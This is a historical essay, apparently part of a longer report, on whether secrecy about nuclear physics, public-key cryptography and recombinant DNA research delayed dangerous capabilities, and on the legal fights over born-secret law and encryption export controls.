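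## Whether nuclear secrecy delayed the spread of the bomb

The first people to restrict nuclear knowledge were physicists, several of them refugees from fascism, who feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. They had no company to protect and could not enforce secrecy. Governments soon took over, and more than 80 years of nuclear secrecy now provide evidence of the benefits and drawbacks of restricting knowledge.

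### The physicists try to keep quiet

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in England, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a particle could make an atom release two more particles, each of those could set off another atom, and the energy would multiply. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard patented the untested idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the version he had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

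In January 1939 news reached New York that neutrons, particles found in atoms, could split uranium atoms, a process called fission. A chain reaction now seemed possible if each split released enough new neutrons to cause more. Szilard, who had moved to New York, urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, an Italian refugee and the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that a chain reaction would happen and taking precautions.

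By mid-March the Columbia physicists had found that fission does release neutrons, about two at a time. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority of his colleagues and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American journal, to hold the papers. Szilard and his friends then tried to recruit everyone else. Authors would still send papers to journals, to prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would receive copies. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted that anyone could hide important results from military experts.

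The plan depended on Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was doing the same experiments. Szilard had written to him in February that a cable about secrecy might follow. Weeks passed without one, and a letter from Fermi didn't mention the subject, so the French published their discovery that fission releases neutrons. When the cable came, they had several reasons to refuse. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He and his colleagues thought bombs were many years away, and they needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power. They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees. A mistaken news report had also led them to believe that Americans had already announced the same discovery.

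Joliot replied that he would publish. In April 1939 his team estimated in *Nature* that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. According to Weart, it led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, which began to support research, and it may have done the same in the Soviet Union.

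This looks like the unilateralist's curse, since one group's decision ended everybody else's restraint. But Joliot's team published partly because it expected others to publish if it didn't, not only because it was the most optimistic about the danger. Weart says the French were wrong about this, because only Columbia was then doing a similar experiment. An agreement between the two laboratories might therefore have kept the number of neutrons secret for a while, though it would have slowed Britain as well as Germany.

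Szilard kept trying to persuade physicists to withhold their results. In April 1940 the US government's uranium committee declined to impose censorship, and an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard had already withheld a paper of his own on reactors. He proposed paying young physicists extra for their silence, since they needed publications to build their reputations. When he asked Fermi to withhold a measurement of how carbon absorbs neutrons, Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the Columbia administrator who had judged secrecy hopeless a year earlier, took Szilard's side this time, and Fermi complied.

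In June the *Physical Review* printed a paper that described the first step towards making plutonium, a new element that could fuel a bomb. The physicists who wrote it had not noticed the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was by then asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee he chaired. The members reviewed them by post, let the harmless ones through and promised to publish the others eventually with their original dates. The papers held back included the discovery of plutonium, which was submitted to the *Physical Review* but not published in detail until after the war, as Bernstein recounts in *Secrets*.

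Within a few weeks Breit's committee controlled all American publication on fission, but the physicists had already published much of the basic science. The controls came about 14 months after Joliot's refusal and 18 months before the United States entered the war.

| Discovery | Date | Where | Status in mid-1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons can split uranium | December 1938 | Germany, Denmark, Sweden | Public |
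| Each fission releases two or three neutrons | March 1939 | United States, France | Public |
| A rare form of uranium, U-235, is the one that splits | March 1939 | United States | Public |
| A reactor can work with the right material to slow the neutrons | June 1939 to February 1940 | United States, France, Germany, Soviet Union | Secret |
| Carbon is a suitable material | Spring 1940 | United States | Secret |
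| Reactors can make plutonium | Spring 1940 | United States | Secret |
| It is possible to separate enough U-235 for a bomb | Spring 1940 | Britain | Secret |

Physicists in four countries had independently worked out that a reactor was possible, so keeping that secret hid little from anyone who could use it. The discoveries of spring 1940 were better candidates for secrecy, and the most famous of them was about carbon.

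### Whether a secret measurement misled Germany

A reactor of the kind these physicists planned needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were heavy water, which is rare, and graphite, a common form of carbon. Fermi's secret measurement showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured a much higher absorption in graphite. Germany turned to heavy water and never got enough of it.

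In the popular version of the story, Bothe made a mistake that Fermi's paper would have corrected, so the physicists' silence kept Hitler from getting a reactor. Weart wrote in 1976 that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, also suggests that the German effort might have gone very differently.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2025), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, used the German wartime reports and a modern computer simulation to check Bothe's experiment. His result was about 20% too high because he relied on an inaccurate earlier measurement, which Fermi also relied on. But Bothe was right that his graphite was unsuitable. It contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly, than any graphite Fermi's team considered.

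The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too. They succeeded after physicists found an exceptionally pure raw material at a company in Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42, and the government gave the work its highest wartime priority. Germany had no comparable supply, and its steel industry was already short of the coke used to make graphite.

Fermi's number would not have been new to the Germans either. Werner Heisenberg, a leader of the German project, had predicted the same figure in 1939. Bothe thought he had disproved it, but within months another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron that explained much of the difference. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the boron and concluded that nobody could make purer carbon in practice. Park and colleagues describe the decision against carbon as a rational response to shortages and wartime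 priorities, although Heisenberg blamed it on Bothe's experiment after the war.

A published American measurement might still have made the Germans doubt Bothe sooner and look harder for clean graphite. A manager at Siemens, which made Bothe's graphite, said in 1947 that the company could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite, but Park and colleagues suspect he was thinking of a process that would not have removed the boron. If they are right, knowing Fermi's result would have done Germany little good. The secrecy may even have misled the British, who, Weart reports, also considered carbon an unlikely moderator.

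Joliot's paper is better evidence for secrecy than the graphite story, because scientists in two countries did act on it. This suggests that publication can bring forward a rival's programme. However, German chemists had discovered fission in Berlin, and their discovery was known internationally, so keeping one later result secret would probably have delayed a rival by months rather than years.

### How the secret got out

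Breit's committee withheld papers on fission, but physicists abroad could still notice that they had stopped appearing. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. Two years later he looked through foreign journals for responses to the discovery and found none. The leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. Flerov concluded that they were working on a secret project, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

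The American project was by then passing to the army, under General Leslie Groves. People in the Manhattan Project, as it became known, received only the information they needed for their own work. Quist traces this rule to civilian science administrators, who adopted it in 1940 to convince the armed forces that academics could keep secrets. The rule delayed the bomb project significantly in at least one case, and it allegedly came close to causing a nuclear accident at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

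The secrecy was partly meant to keep Congress from cancelling the bomb project, the historian Alex Wellerstein writes in his response to Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023) in *Roundtable Review 15-11*, a discussion of his book *Restricted Data: The History of Nuclear Secrecy in the United States*. Few elected representatives knew what they were paying for. Soviet intelligence knew more, because Klaus Fuchs and other spies inside the project were passing it information. The Soviet physicists did more than copy what Fuchs gave them. In an interview with D’Agostino (2021) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Wellerstein says they used it to coordinate their research and check their results, and as a goal.

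The US government published its own account, the Smyth Report by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, on August 12, 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima. Groves and his advisers allowed Smyth to include facts that readers needed to understand the project, that scientists already knew or could deduce, or that had no bearing on production. The report covered physics and administration at length but included little about the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering that had taken most of the effort. As a result, the public came to think of the bomb as a triumph of physics, and the practical methods stayed secret.

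Soviet bomb designers read the report, which was available in Russian by late 1946, and tested their first bomb in 1949. Even where they had full American details, they often had to work out the properties of their own materials, because Soviet glue, washers and solder differed from American ones. Documents and spies helped them but could not replace the industrial work. The bombing of Hiroshima had already shown the most important secret, that an atomic bomb would work.

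### Information that is secret from birth

After the war, Congress had to decide what to do with the Manhattan Project's secrets. The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, from December 1945, left basic science free and restricted only technical information, but legislators found it hard to separate the two. While a committee was still working on the bill, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, reports that Groves had leaked the news, and that the strict secrecy category in the final law might never have existed without the leak.

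The 1946 act called this category Restricted Data. It covered all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing the materials that fuel them, and using those materials to generate power. The act is the source of the "born secret" or "born classified" doctrine that inspired the draft AI treaty's secrecy rules. Under this doctrine, a retired engineer who thinks of a new atomic weapon at home has created Restricted Data, even if she has never worked for the government or seen a classified document.

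Other government information becomes secret only when an official decides that it is sensitive, so somebody can ask who decided and why. Under born secret law, Restricted Data is secret without any such decision, and officials can only decide to release it. This makes it unusually hard to hold anyone to account, because no official chose to make the information secret and nobody has to reconsider it by a set date. A former classification officer whom Quist quotes said that the words "born classified" gave people in his profession "unanswerable authority". Wellerstein told D'Agostino that about three people probably drafted the born secret clause.

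The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the new system, soon applied it to the press. In 1950 it objected to an article about the hydrogen bomb in *Scientific American*. The magazine changed the text and burned 3,000 copies it had already printed. The Commission also kept its early work on the hydrogen bomb from its military liaison committee.

### Three physicists and a library

By 1964 four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and President Kennedy had warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers in the 1970s. The Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, a US centre for weapons research, ran the Nth Country Experiment to find out how far a small country could get towards building a bomb without access to secret information (National Security Archive, 2025).

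Livermore gave the task to two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Using only public sources, they had to design a nuclear weapon that would have a significant military effect and that a small country could build in small numbers. They could ask for computer calculations and other technical help, but they communicated with their supervisors in writing so that nobody's reaction could give them a hint.

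The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment finished a draft of their report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. A machine shop could have made the device from their drawings, and Livermore's experts judged that it would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The physicists had chosen the more difficult of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because it interested them more, and they said they could have finished the other type much sooner. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, notes that this was an official study and that it found essentially no secrets left in the design of nuclear weapons.

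The experiment has several limits. Nobody built the device. The three men ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and James Frank, who edited the report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same work. The three had Livermore's computers and library, and they noted possible security leaks at the laboratory and in the published literature. They saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing one. Frank added that skill and judgement, which are forms of tacit knowledge, are much harder to pass on than blueprints.

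The design was also cheap compared with the plant needed to make the plutonium. The report estimated that the plant would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. Even at a generous $100,000 for each year of a physicist's time, the design would have cost $300,000, or 0.5% of the plant's cost.

Born-secret law applied to the experiment itself. The physicists needed security clearances because anything useful they thought of would be classified at once. The government still withholds their bibliography, although it lists only public sources. Withholding it makes some sense, since a list of the useful books would save another team much of the searching. But it means the government treats the selection as secret after conceding that the facts are not, an idea a court had to consider in 1979.

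### The hydrogen bomb article

Howard Morland was a freelance writer with an economics degree and five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. He believed that secrecy kept the public from debating nuclear weapons properly. Over six months he interviewed government employees, toured weapons plants with official permission and read published sources, including encyclopedia articles. When a congressman submitted questions for him about plutonium production, the Department of Energy classified the questions. Morland then wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, describing how he thought a hydrogen bomb worked.

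The magazine sent a copy to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. When the editors refused, the government asked a federal court for a prior restraint, an order that blocks material before it is published.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), the judge wrote that he knew of no earlier American ban of this kind. He granted the ban in late March, mainly because of what he called the "disparity of risk". He reasoned that a wrong decision against the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press but could be corrected by later judges or legislators, while a wrong decision against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all."

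This comparison considers how bad each mistake would be but not how likely. Warren's view of the likelihood was much less alarming. He thought the article was "probably not" a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb also requires a large, sophisticated industry and skilled scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid failed approaches and build a bomb sooner. That could still be a good reason to delete a few paragraphs, and he saw no reason why the public debate needed the technical details. However, a judge who weighs only the worst outcomes would have to side with the government whenever it said that annihilation was possible.

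Warren also had trouble judging the evidence. Distinguished physicists gave sworn statements on both sides. He declined to appoint a panel of independent experts because he expected it only to add more opinions. He offered mediation by a panel with security clearances, but the mediation did not take place. The court heard the most sensitive evidence in private. Morland and his editors stayed away because a clearance would have required them to accept limits on what they could publish. Their lawyers accepted clearances and then could not tell their clients what they had heard.

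The ban lasted about six months. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found detailed government reports on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said it had declassified them by mistake, and Warren ruled that the mistake did not make them public. Scientists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator to complain that the government had in effect confirmed in its court papers that Morland's description was largely correct. The department classified their letter, but a student newspaper in California printed it. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published another letter, from a computer programmer who collected nuclear information as a hobby and had worked out his own design. The government then dropped the case as pointless.

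The US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in October, and its entry in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) gives no reasons. *The Progressive* published the article in November, and the Justice Department later said it would not prosecute anyone.

No higher court has decided whether the government may ban a private citizen from publishing what he worked out himself, or whether public facts can become secret when someone puts them together. Congress held hearings on the "born secret" law and did not change it. Parker (2009) says in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Warren's opinion still provides precedent, but a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

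Little evidence so far supports Warren's fear that Morland's article would speed up the spread of hydrogen bombs. Five countries had them in 1979. India said in 1998 that it had tested one, and North Korea has since made the same claim, but outside experts dispute both. If either test succeeded, it took place more than 18 years after the article appeared.

### How much of the delay secrecy explains

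Wellerstein doubts that secrecy has often decided which countries got the bomb. He told D'Agostino that written information usually does not explain why countries that tried to build one succeeded or failed. Politics, expense, treaties, allies, enemies and saboteurs explain more. He thinks nuclear secrets have some value, but much less than the secrecy system implies.

The Nth Country Experiment supports him. If a small team could design a working bomb from public sources by 1967, secrecy about basic design cannot be the main reason only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Most other countries lack plutonium or highly enriched uranium, or have decided they don't want a bomb. According to Wilson, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, argued soon after the war for focusing on control of nuclear materials rather than documents.

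Supporters of secrecy can reply that it can be useful without stopping a country from building a bomb. If missing information adds a few years or a few hundred million dollars to a weapons programme, diplomats have more time to persuade the government to abandon it. Wellerstein calls this the most charitable argument for secrecy and says it isn't crazy, though the evidence for it is hard to establish. Governments that give up on a bomb rarely say whether missing information influenced their decision.

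Secrecy and control of materials also overlap, because a country that knows how to make bomb fuel can make its own. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took designs for uranium-enriching centrifuges from the Netherlands to Pakistan, where they helped the government build a bomb. This is probably the best evidence that some nuclear secrets are worth keeping. Khan's network later sold centrifuge equipment and weapon drawings to Libya, but the drawings were of little use to a country that couldn't yet make the fuel, and Libya gave up its programme in 2003 without producing a weapon.

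The National Security Archive takes a position between the two. It calls access to these materials the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, but finds it hard to fault special protection for design information. The evidence fits this position fairly well, particularly if the protection also covers methods of producing the fuel. But the evidence doesn't justify a law that makes almost everything about nuclear weapons secret by default and sets no date for release.

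Such a law tends to keep growing because each decision to withhold something looks sensible on its own. Releasing one measurement might slightly help research in another field, but in the worst case it might help a hostile government, so an official who compares the two will usually hold it back for the time being. After thousands of these decisions, Wellerstein says, nuclear policy has become isolated, and even scholars assume they know too little to discuss subjects such as the president's power to order a nuclear attack. He believes this silence contributed to the enormous size of the American arsenal in the Cold War.

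The secrecy also hid wrongdoing whose disclosure would not have helped anyone build a bomb. After the Cold War, the government disclosed that it had never officially announced roughly a fifth of its nuclear tests, and that in the 1940s researchers had carried out radiation experiments on people without their informed consent.

Wellerstein has some sympathy for the censors. In the archives he mostly found reasonable people who argued among themselves about what to release and could not predict the consequences. They often could not justify a refusal without revealing the secret. He also noticed that campaigners against secrecy usually accepted that some things should stay secret, but trusted only themselves to decide which.

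In the 1990s officials tried consulting historians and people who lived near weapons plants or downwind of test sites. Wellerstein thinks this could at least make decisions feel less arbitrary, since officials can give a general reason for a refusal, such as terrorism, without revealing secrets. But the government soon reversed much of that decade's openness, citing the need to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Wellerstein advises people now considering secrecy in other sciences that these systems are "easier to create than to un-create."

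## How public cryptography escaped government control

In the late 1970s the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, wanted Congress to restrict research on codes much as Congress had restricted research on atomic weapons. Academics had just published an encryption method that the agency regarded as classified, though they had invented it without seeing any secret documents. Officials tried for more than 20 years to slow the spread of such methods, and mostly gave up in 2000.

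### How strangers can share a secret

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key, usually by meeting or by trusting a courier. Every pair needed its own key, so a network of 1,000 people required 499,500 keys. Governments could pay for couriers to deliver their keys, but a shop couldn't send a courier to every customer.

Public-key cryptography removes the need to share a secret in advance. In *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, Singh compares it to handing out open padlocks. Bob leaves copies of his padlock at post offices, and Alice uses one to lock a box that only Bob's key can open. The mathematical version needs a calculation that is easy to do but hard to undo, such as multiplying two large prime numbers.

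For example, suppose Bob picks the primes 2 and 11. He publishes their product, 22, along with the number 7, and uses the primes to work out a secret number, 3. To send him the message 6, Alice raises 6 to the power of 7, which gives 279,936. She divides that by 22 and sends the remainder, 8. Bob raises 8 to the power of 3, which gives 512. He divides that by 22 and gets a remainder of 6, which is Alice's message. An eavesdropper who knows 22, 7 and 8 still needs the two primes to find Bob's secret number. Anyone can split 22 into 2 and 11, but no ordinary computer can split the product in a reasonable time when each prime is several hundred digits long.

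### The same discovery twice

James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, described the idea of public-key cryptography in a secret paper in January 1970 but had no mathematics to make it work. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, who had been at the agency for six weeks, found a method using prime numbers in one evening. His colleague Malcolm Williamson found another. GCHQ told its intelligence allies about the discovery but didn't use it, because computers of the time would have made it slow and expensive, as Cocks explains in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*.

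At Stanford University, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the public-key idea in November 1976, along with a method like Williamson's. Ralph Merkle, who became Hellman's student, had reached a similar idea on his own. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT arrived at the same method as Cocks, now called RSA after their initials. Cocks learned of their work while reading *Scientific American* over lunch.

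GCHQ kept its work officially secret for 24 years, until December 1997, but it had Cocks's method to itself for only about four. Academics then discovered the method independently while trying to protect commercial computers, a problem that few people in government had yet noticed. When Diffie met Ellis in 1982, Ellis told him, "you did more with it than we did", according to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*, but revealed nothing else.

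The four-year gap is only one case, and secrets probably tend to last longer. Outsiders can measure such a gap only if somebody rediscovers the idea and the agency later admits to having had it first. GCHQ may have other ideas that nobody else has thought of, and those would not be counted.

### From a threatening letter to voluntary review

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that a forthcoming symposium on cryptography might break the law on arms exports. He gave only his home address, but reporters discovered that he worked for the NSA. Admiral Bobby Inman, who became its director at about the same time, denied that the NSA had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

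Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), in an article for Stanford's alumni magazine, reports that Hellman had already asked the NSA which subjects to avoid, but its staff would not tell him. Stanford's lawyer thought he could legally publish, but advised against letting his students present their own papers, since the university might find it harder to pay for their defence. At the symposium that October, Merkle and another student, Steve Pohlig, stood on the stage while Hellman spoke for them, and nobody was prosecuted.

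In 1978 the Patent Office told George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, that he could go to prison for two years if he disclosed an encryption device he had invented. Wallerstein (1982) reports in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the office didn't justify the order, set an end date or mention any way to appeal. After public protests it withdrew the order within months, along with another on a voice scrambler that three Seattle engineers had hoped to sell.

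Inman wanted restraint because foreign governments that read the new research might adopt codes the NSA couldn't break, or notice weaknesses in the codes they already used. Published work might also expose American codes, which take decades to replace. Wallerstein notes that some American equipment in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the NSA was designing systems to last until 2030. The academics' interest also puzzled Inman, because the only early buyers of encryption he knew of, apart from governments, were drug dealers.

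Hellman accepted that secrecy about codes had helped the Allies win the war. But he argued that businesses now depended on computers, and that leaving them with poor encryption also threatened national security. The White House had recognised part of this problem in 1976, when it issued a directive ordering planning to give all users of public telecommunications a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications* (2012).

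Inman's lawyers drafted a bill creating a board that could restrict sensitive research on codes for up to five years, with prison for anyone who disobeyed. It had no chance in Congress, so he turned to persuasion. In 1980 a higher education association set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not assess the need for secrecy. None of its members had sought security clearance for the work, so they accepted the need as a working hypothesis.

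The group recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. Authors who disagreed could go to a committee, but they could ignore its advice. The NSA's director would choose two of the committee's members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three. Davida cast the only vote against the plan, fearing it would lead to compulsory controls.

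By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases with the authors. The burden was light, and the appeals committee gave the agency's critics a recourse they had lacked. But the system had hardly been tested, because the most important papers had appeared before it began. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" would slip through, and an author could decline to submit one. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law review article, judged the voluntary system a failure and called for legislation. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the system lasted about ten years and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied.

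The NSA also tried to influence which research other agencies funded. It had reviewed and approved the grant application that paid for Rivest's work on RSA. According to an internal history, later declassified, the proposal was too general for the agency's reviewers to spot the threat. Rivest may not have known what he would discover either.

### Rules for university research

A wider panel of the National Academies, led by the physicist Dale Corson, considered whether universities were leaking military technology to the Soviet Union. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), concluded that a great deal was leaking but very little of it came from universities and open science. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment", meaning staying ahead through better research, to security by secrecy.

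The Corson panel would have allowed restrictions on university research only if the technology met four conditions:

- It was moving quickly from basic science to use.
- It had direct military uses, or was a dual-use production technique.
- It would soon give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit.
- No other country could supply it, except friendly ones with equally secure controls.

Public-key cryptography might well have failed the third test in 1977, because GCHQ had found it too expensive to use. The panel accepted a 60-day government review of manuscripts from the few projects that met all four conditions but didn't need to be classified, after which the university could publish. In the National Academies' recommendations, the panel also asked the government to keep a regular count of such restrictions.

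The panel doubted that other fields could copy the review of cryptography papers. Wallerstein explains why in a study for the panel. Only a few dozen people worked on cryptography, they published fewer than 100 papers a year, and few of those caused trouble. The NSA also understood the subject well because it used cryptography every day.

President Reagan's 1985 directive NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, left fundamental research unrestricted unless the government classified it. It told agencies to decide whether to classify federally funded work before they awarded a grant, which spared scientists from vague rules that officials might apply after a discovery. But the directive made an exception for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which included arms export law. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*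 warned at the time that the directive contained a loophole.

### Software as a weapon

American export rules treated encryption software as a munition, so sending it abroad without a licence could be a crime. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread overseas through the internet. Federal authorities investigated for about three years whether he had illegally exported a munition, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

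Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. Its source code, the text that programmers write and read, filled less than four printed pages. Officials said he needed a licence for the program, his instructions in English and the academic paper explaining the idea. They dropped the claim about the paper after he sued.

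In 1996, the US government moved control over exports of most civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, but the new rules treated printed and electronic code differently. An American could mail a printed book of code to a foreigner but needed a licence to send the same code on a floppy disk. Posting the code online normally counted as an export, since foreigners could read it.

In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. Fletcher (1999) wrote for the majority in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The majority therefore held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint without the safeguards the Constitution requires. Officials had no clear criteria, could delay indefinitely by referring an application to the president, and did not have to defend a refusal in court.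 The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, replied that most people want encryption code in order to run it, and that the rules governed a tool for building "the encryption machine" rather than speech.

Nelson had a point, since few customers read the code that protects their credit cards. But the majority's objections to the procedure would apply even to a tool that deserved restriction, because applicants could not find out what the rule was or force an independent review of a refusal.

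Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, withdrew the opinion that September so that a larger panel could reconsider the case. The government relaxed the rules on January 14, 2000, before the panel could rehear it, and people could generally post encryption source code online if they notified officials. Bernstein thought the new rules still went too far. Brausch (2016), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a summary of the case, explains that a judge dismissed his challenge in 2003 because he lacked standing, meaning that he couldn't show that the rules threatened him personally. As in the *Progressive* case, the government retreated before a higher court could settle the constitutional question. That question may return if officials apply export controls to AI models.

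Commercial pressure probably mattered as much as the lawsuit. By 1994 encryption products were on sale in dozens of countries, so the rules were driving customers away from American companies without keeping encryption from foreigners.

### Who gained and who lost

Public-key cryptography lets people bank, shop and send private messages online without agreeing on a secret key beforehand. In *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech he gave as director of GCHQ, Hannigan (2016) said that almost every aspect of online life relies on it. He also admitted that his agency had not been keen to share its ideas with academics.

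Intelligence agencies seem to have lost less than they feared, at least at first. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that encryption spread more slowly than he had expected, so less foreign traffic became unreadable. People who used strong encryption often made mistakes that gave the agencies access. Inman has also changed his priorities. After thieves stole parts of the F-35 fighter's design, he said that if he faced the same decision again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make good encryption available.

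The police have a stronger complaint, because strong encryption later became standard on ordinary phones and messaging services. Hannigan's examples include terrorism, kidnapping and the live streaming of child abuse, where investigators may have a warrant and a named suspect but no way to read the messages in time. Nobody has published a reliable count of the crimes that encryption has made impossible to solve, and the agencies best able to produce one have a stake in the result. Despite these cases, Hannigan opposed banning or weakening encryption and wanted elected representatives to set the limits.

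Governments had already tried weakening public cryptography. In the 1970s the NSA helped shape the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, which banks came to use widely. IBM's design had a 64-bit key, the NSA wanted 48 bits, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try. The table assumes a computer that tests a billion keys a second.

| Key length | Where it was used or proposed | Time to try every key |
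|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Usual limit for exported software in the 1990s | 18 minutes |
| 48 bits | The NSA's proposal for DES | 3 days |
| 56 bits | DES as adopted | 2.3 years |
| 64 bits | IBM's original design for DES | 585 years |
| 128 bits | Common today | More than a billion trillion years |

Critics openly accused the NSA of wanting an encryption standard that it could break. A Senate committee investigated and cleared the agency, and in 1979 Inman called the allegation that the NSA had tampered with DES to weaken it "totally false". Corrigan-Gibbs concludes from the declassified history that Inman's denial was misleading at best. Outside experts could criticise the short key, but they couldn't see the negotiations that had produced it.

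The weak export versions outlasted the policy behind them because many websites and browsers continued to support them for compatibility long after 2000. In 2015 researchers announced two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which someone able to interfere with a connection could make modern software use the old, breakable keys. The export rules had aimed to keep foreign messages readable, but the attacks put Americans' messages at risk too.

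In 1993 the White House proposed a different compromise, which ACM (1994), a report by a panel of computing experts, examined in detail. Telephones would contain strong encryption, but two government agencies would each hold half of a spare key and release it only to investigators with legal authority. Like some other schemes, this divided the gatekeeper's power, but both halves of the key stayed within the same government, and few customers wanted to buy such a phone.

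### Why other fields may differ

Encryption mainly protects the people who use it. It can hide a criminal's plans, but it doesn't injure anyone directly. A method for making a virus deadlier is mainly dangerous, since most people could do nothing useful with it. If publishing RSA had been a mistake, spies and detectives would have lost evidence over many years and could have looked for other sources. A mistake about a pathogen could kill millions before anyone corrected it.

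The difficulty of controlling cryptography may extend to more fields than the benefits of openness do. Academics could rediscover public-key cryptography with pencil and paper, and anyone with a computer could use it, so the government had no scarce material to guard. A dangerous idea with the same features would be just as hard to contain.

Hellman came to doubt how he had made his decision, though not the decision itself. He admits that during the dispute he was thinking more about his influence on the world than about what was right. Years later he watched a documentary in which Manhattan Project scientists explained why they had kept working on the bomb after Germany's defeat, and he recognised the same habit of choosing first and finding reasons afterwards. He told Corrigan-Gibbs he would still have done most of what he did, but that it "could have been something as bad as inventing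 nuclear weapons".

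## How biologists have judged which results to withhold

Biologists have mostly decided for themselves which work in their field is too dangerous, without an agency like the NSA pressing for secrecy. They understand the risks better than most officials do, but they also want to run the experiments and publish the results. Since the 1970s, they have successfully paused research, tried and failed to censor results, and kept information secret without protecting anyone.

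### Asilomar

In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The committee worried most about giving bacteria new toxins, resistance to antibiotics, or genes from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, on February 24–27, 1975, described in the *Report of the Organizing Committee* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975). The participants agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety rules for potentially more dangerous experiments, and not to do a few of the riskiest ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these rules into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years because the feared accidents had not happened.

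The scientists at Asilomar had restricted experiments rather than results, so nobody had to keep a secret, and anyone could find out what they had paused and why. The field was also small and new, which made it easier to reach everyone involved.

The organisers of Asilomar limited the discussion to laboratory accidents and deliberately left out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. This made it easier to agree in four days. But Asilomar offered little guidance on what to publish, because safety rules that help scientists prevent accidents don't constrain a malicious reader of a published paper.

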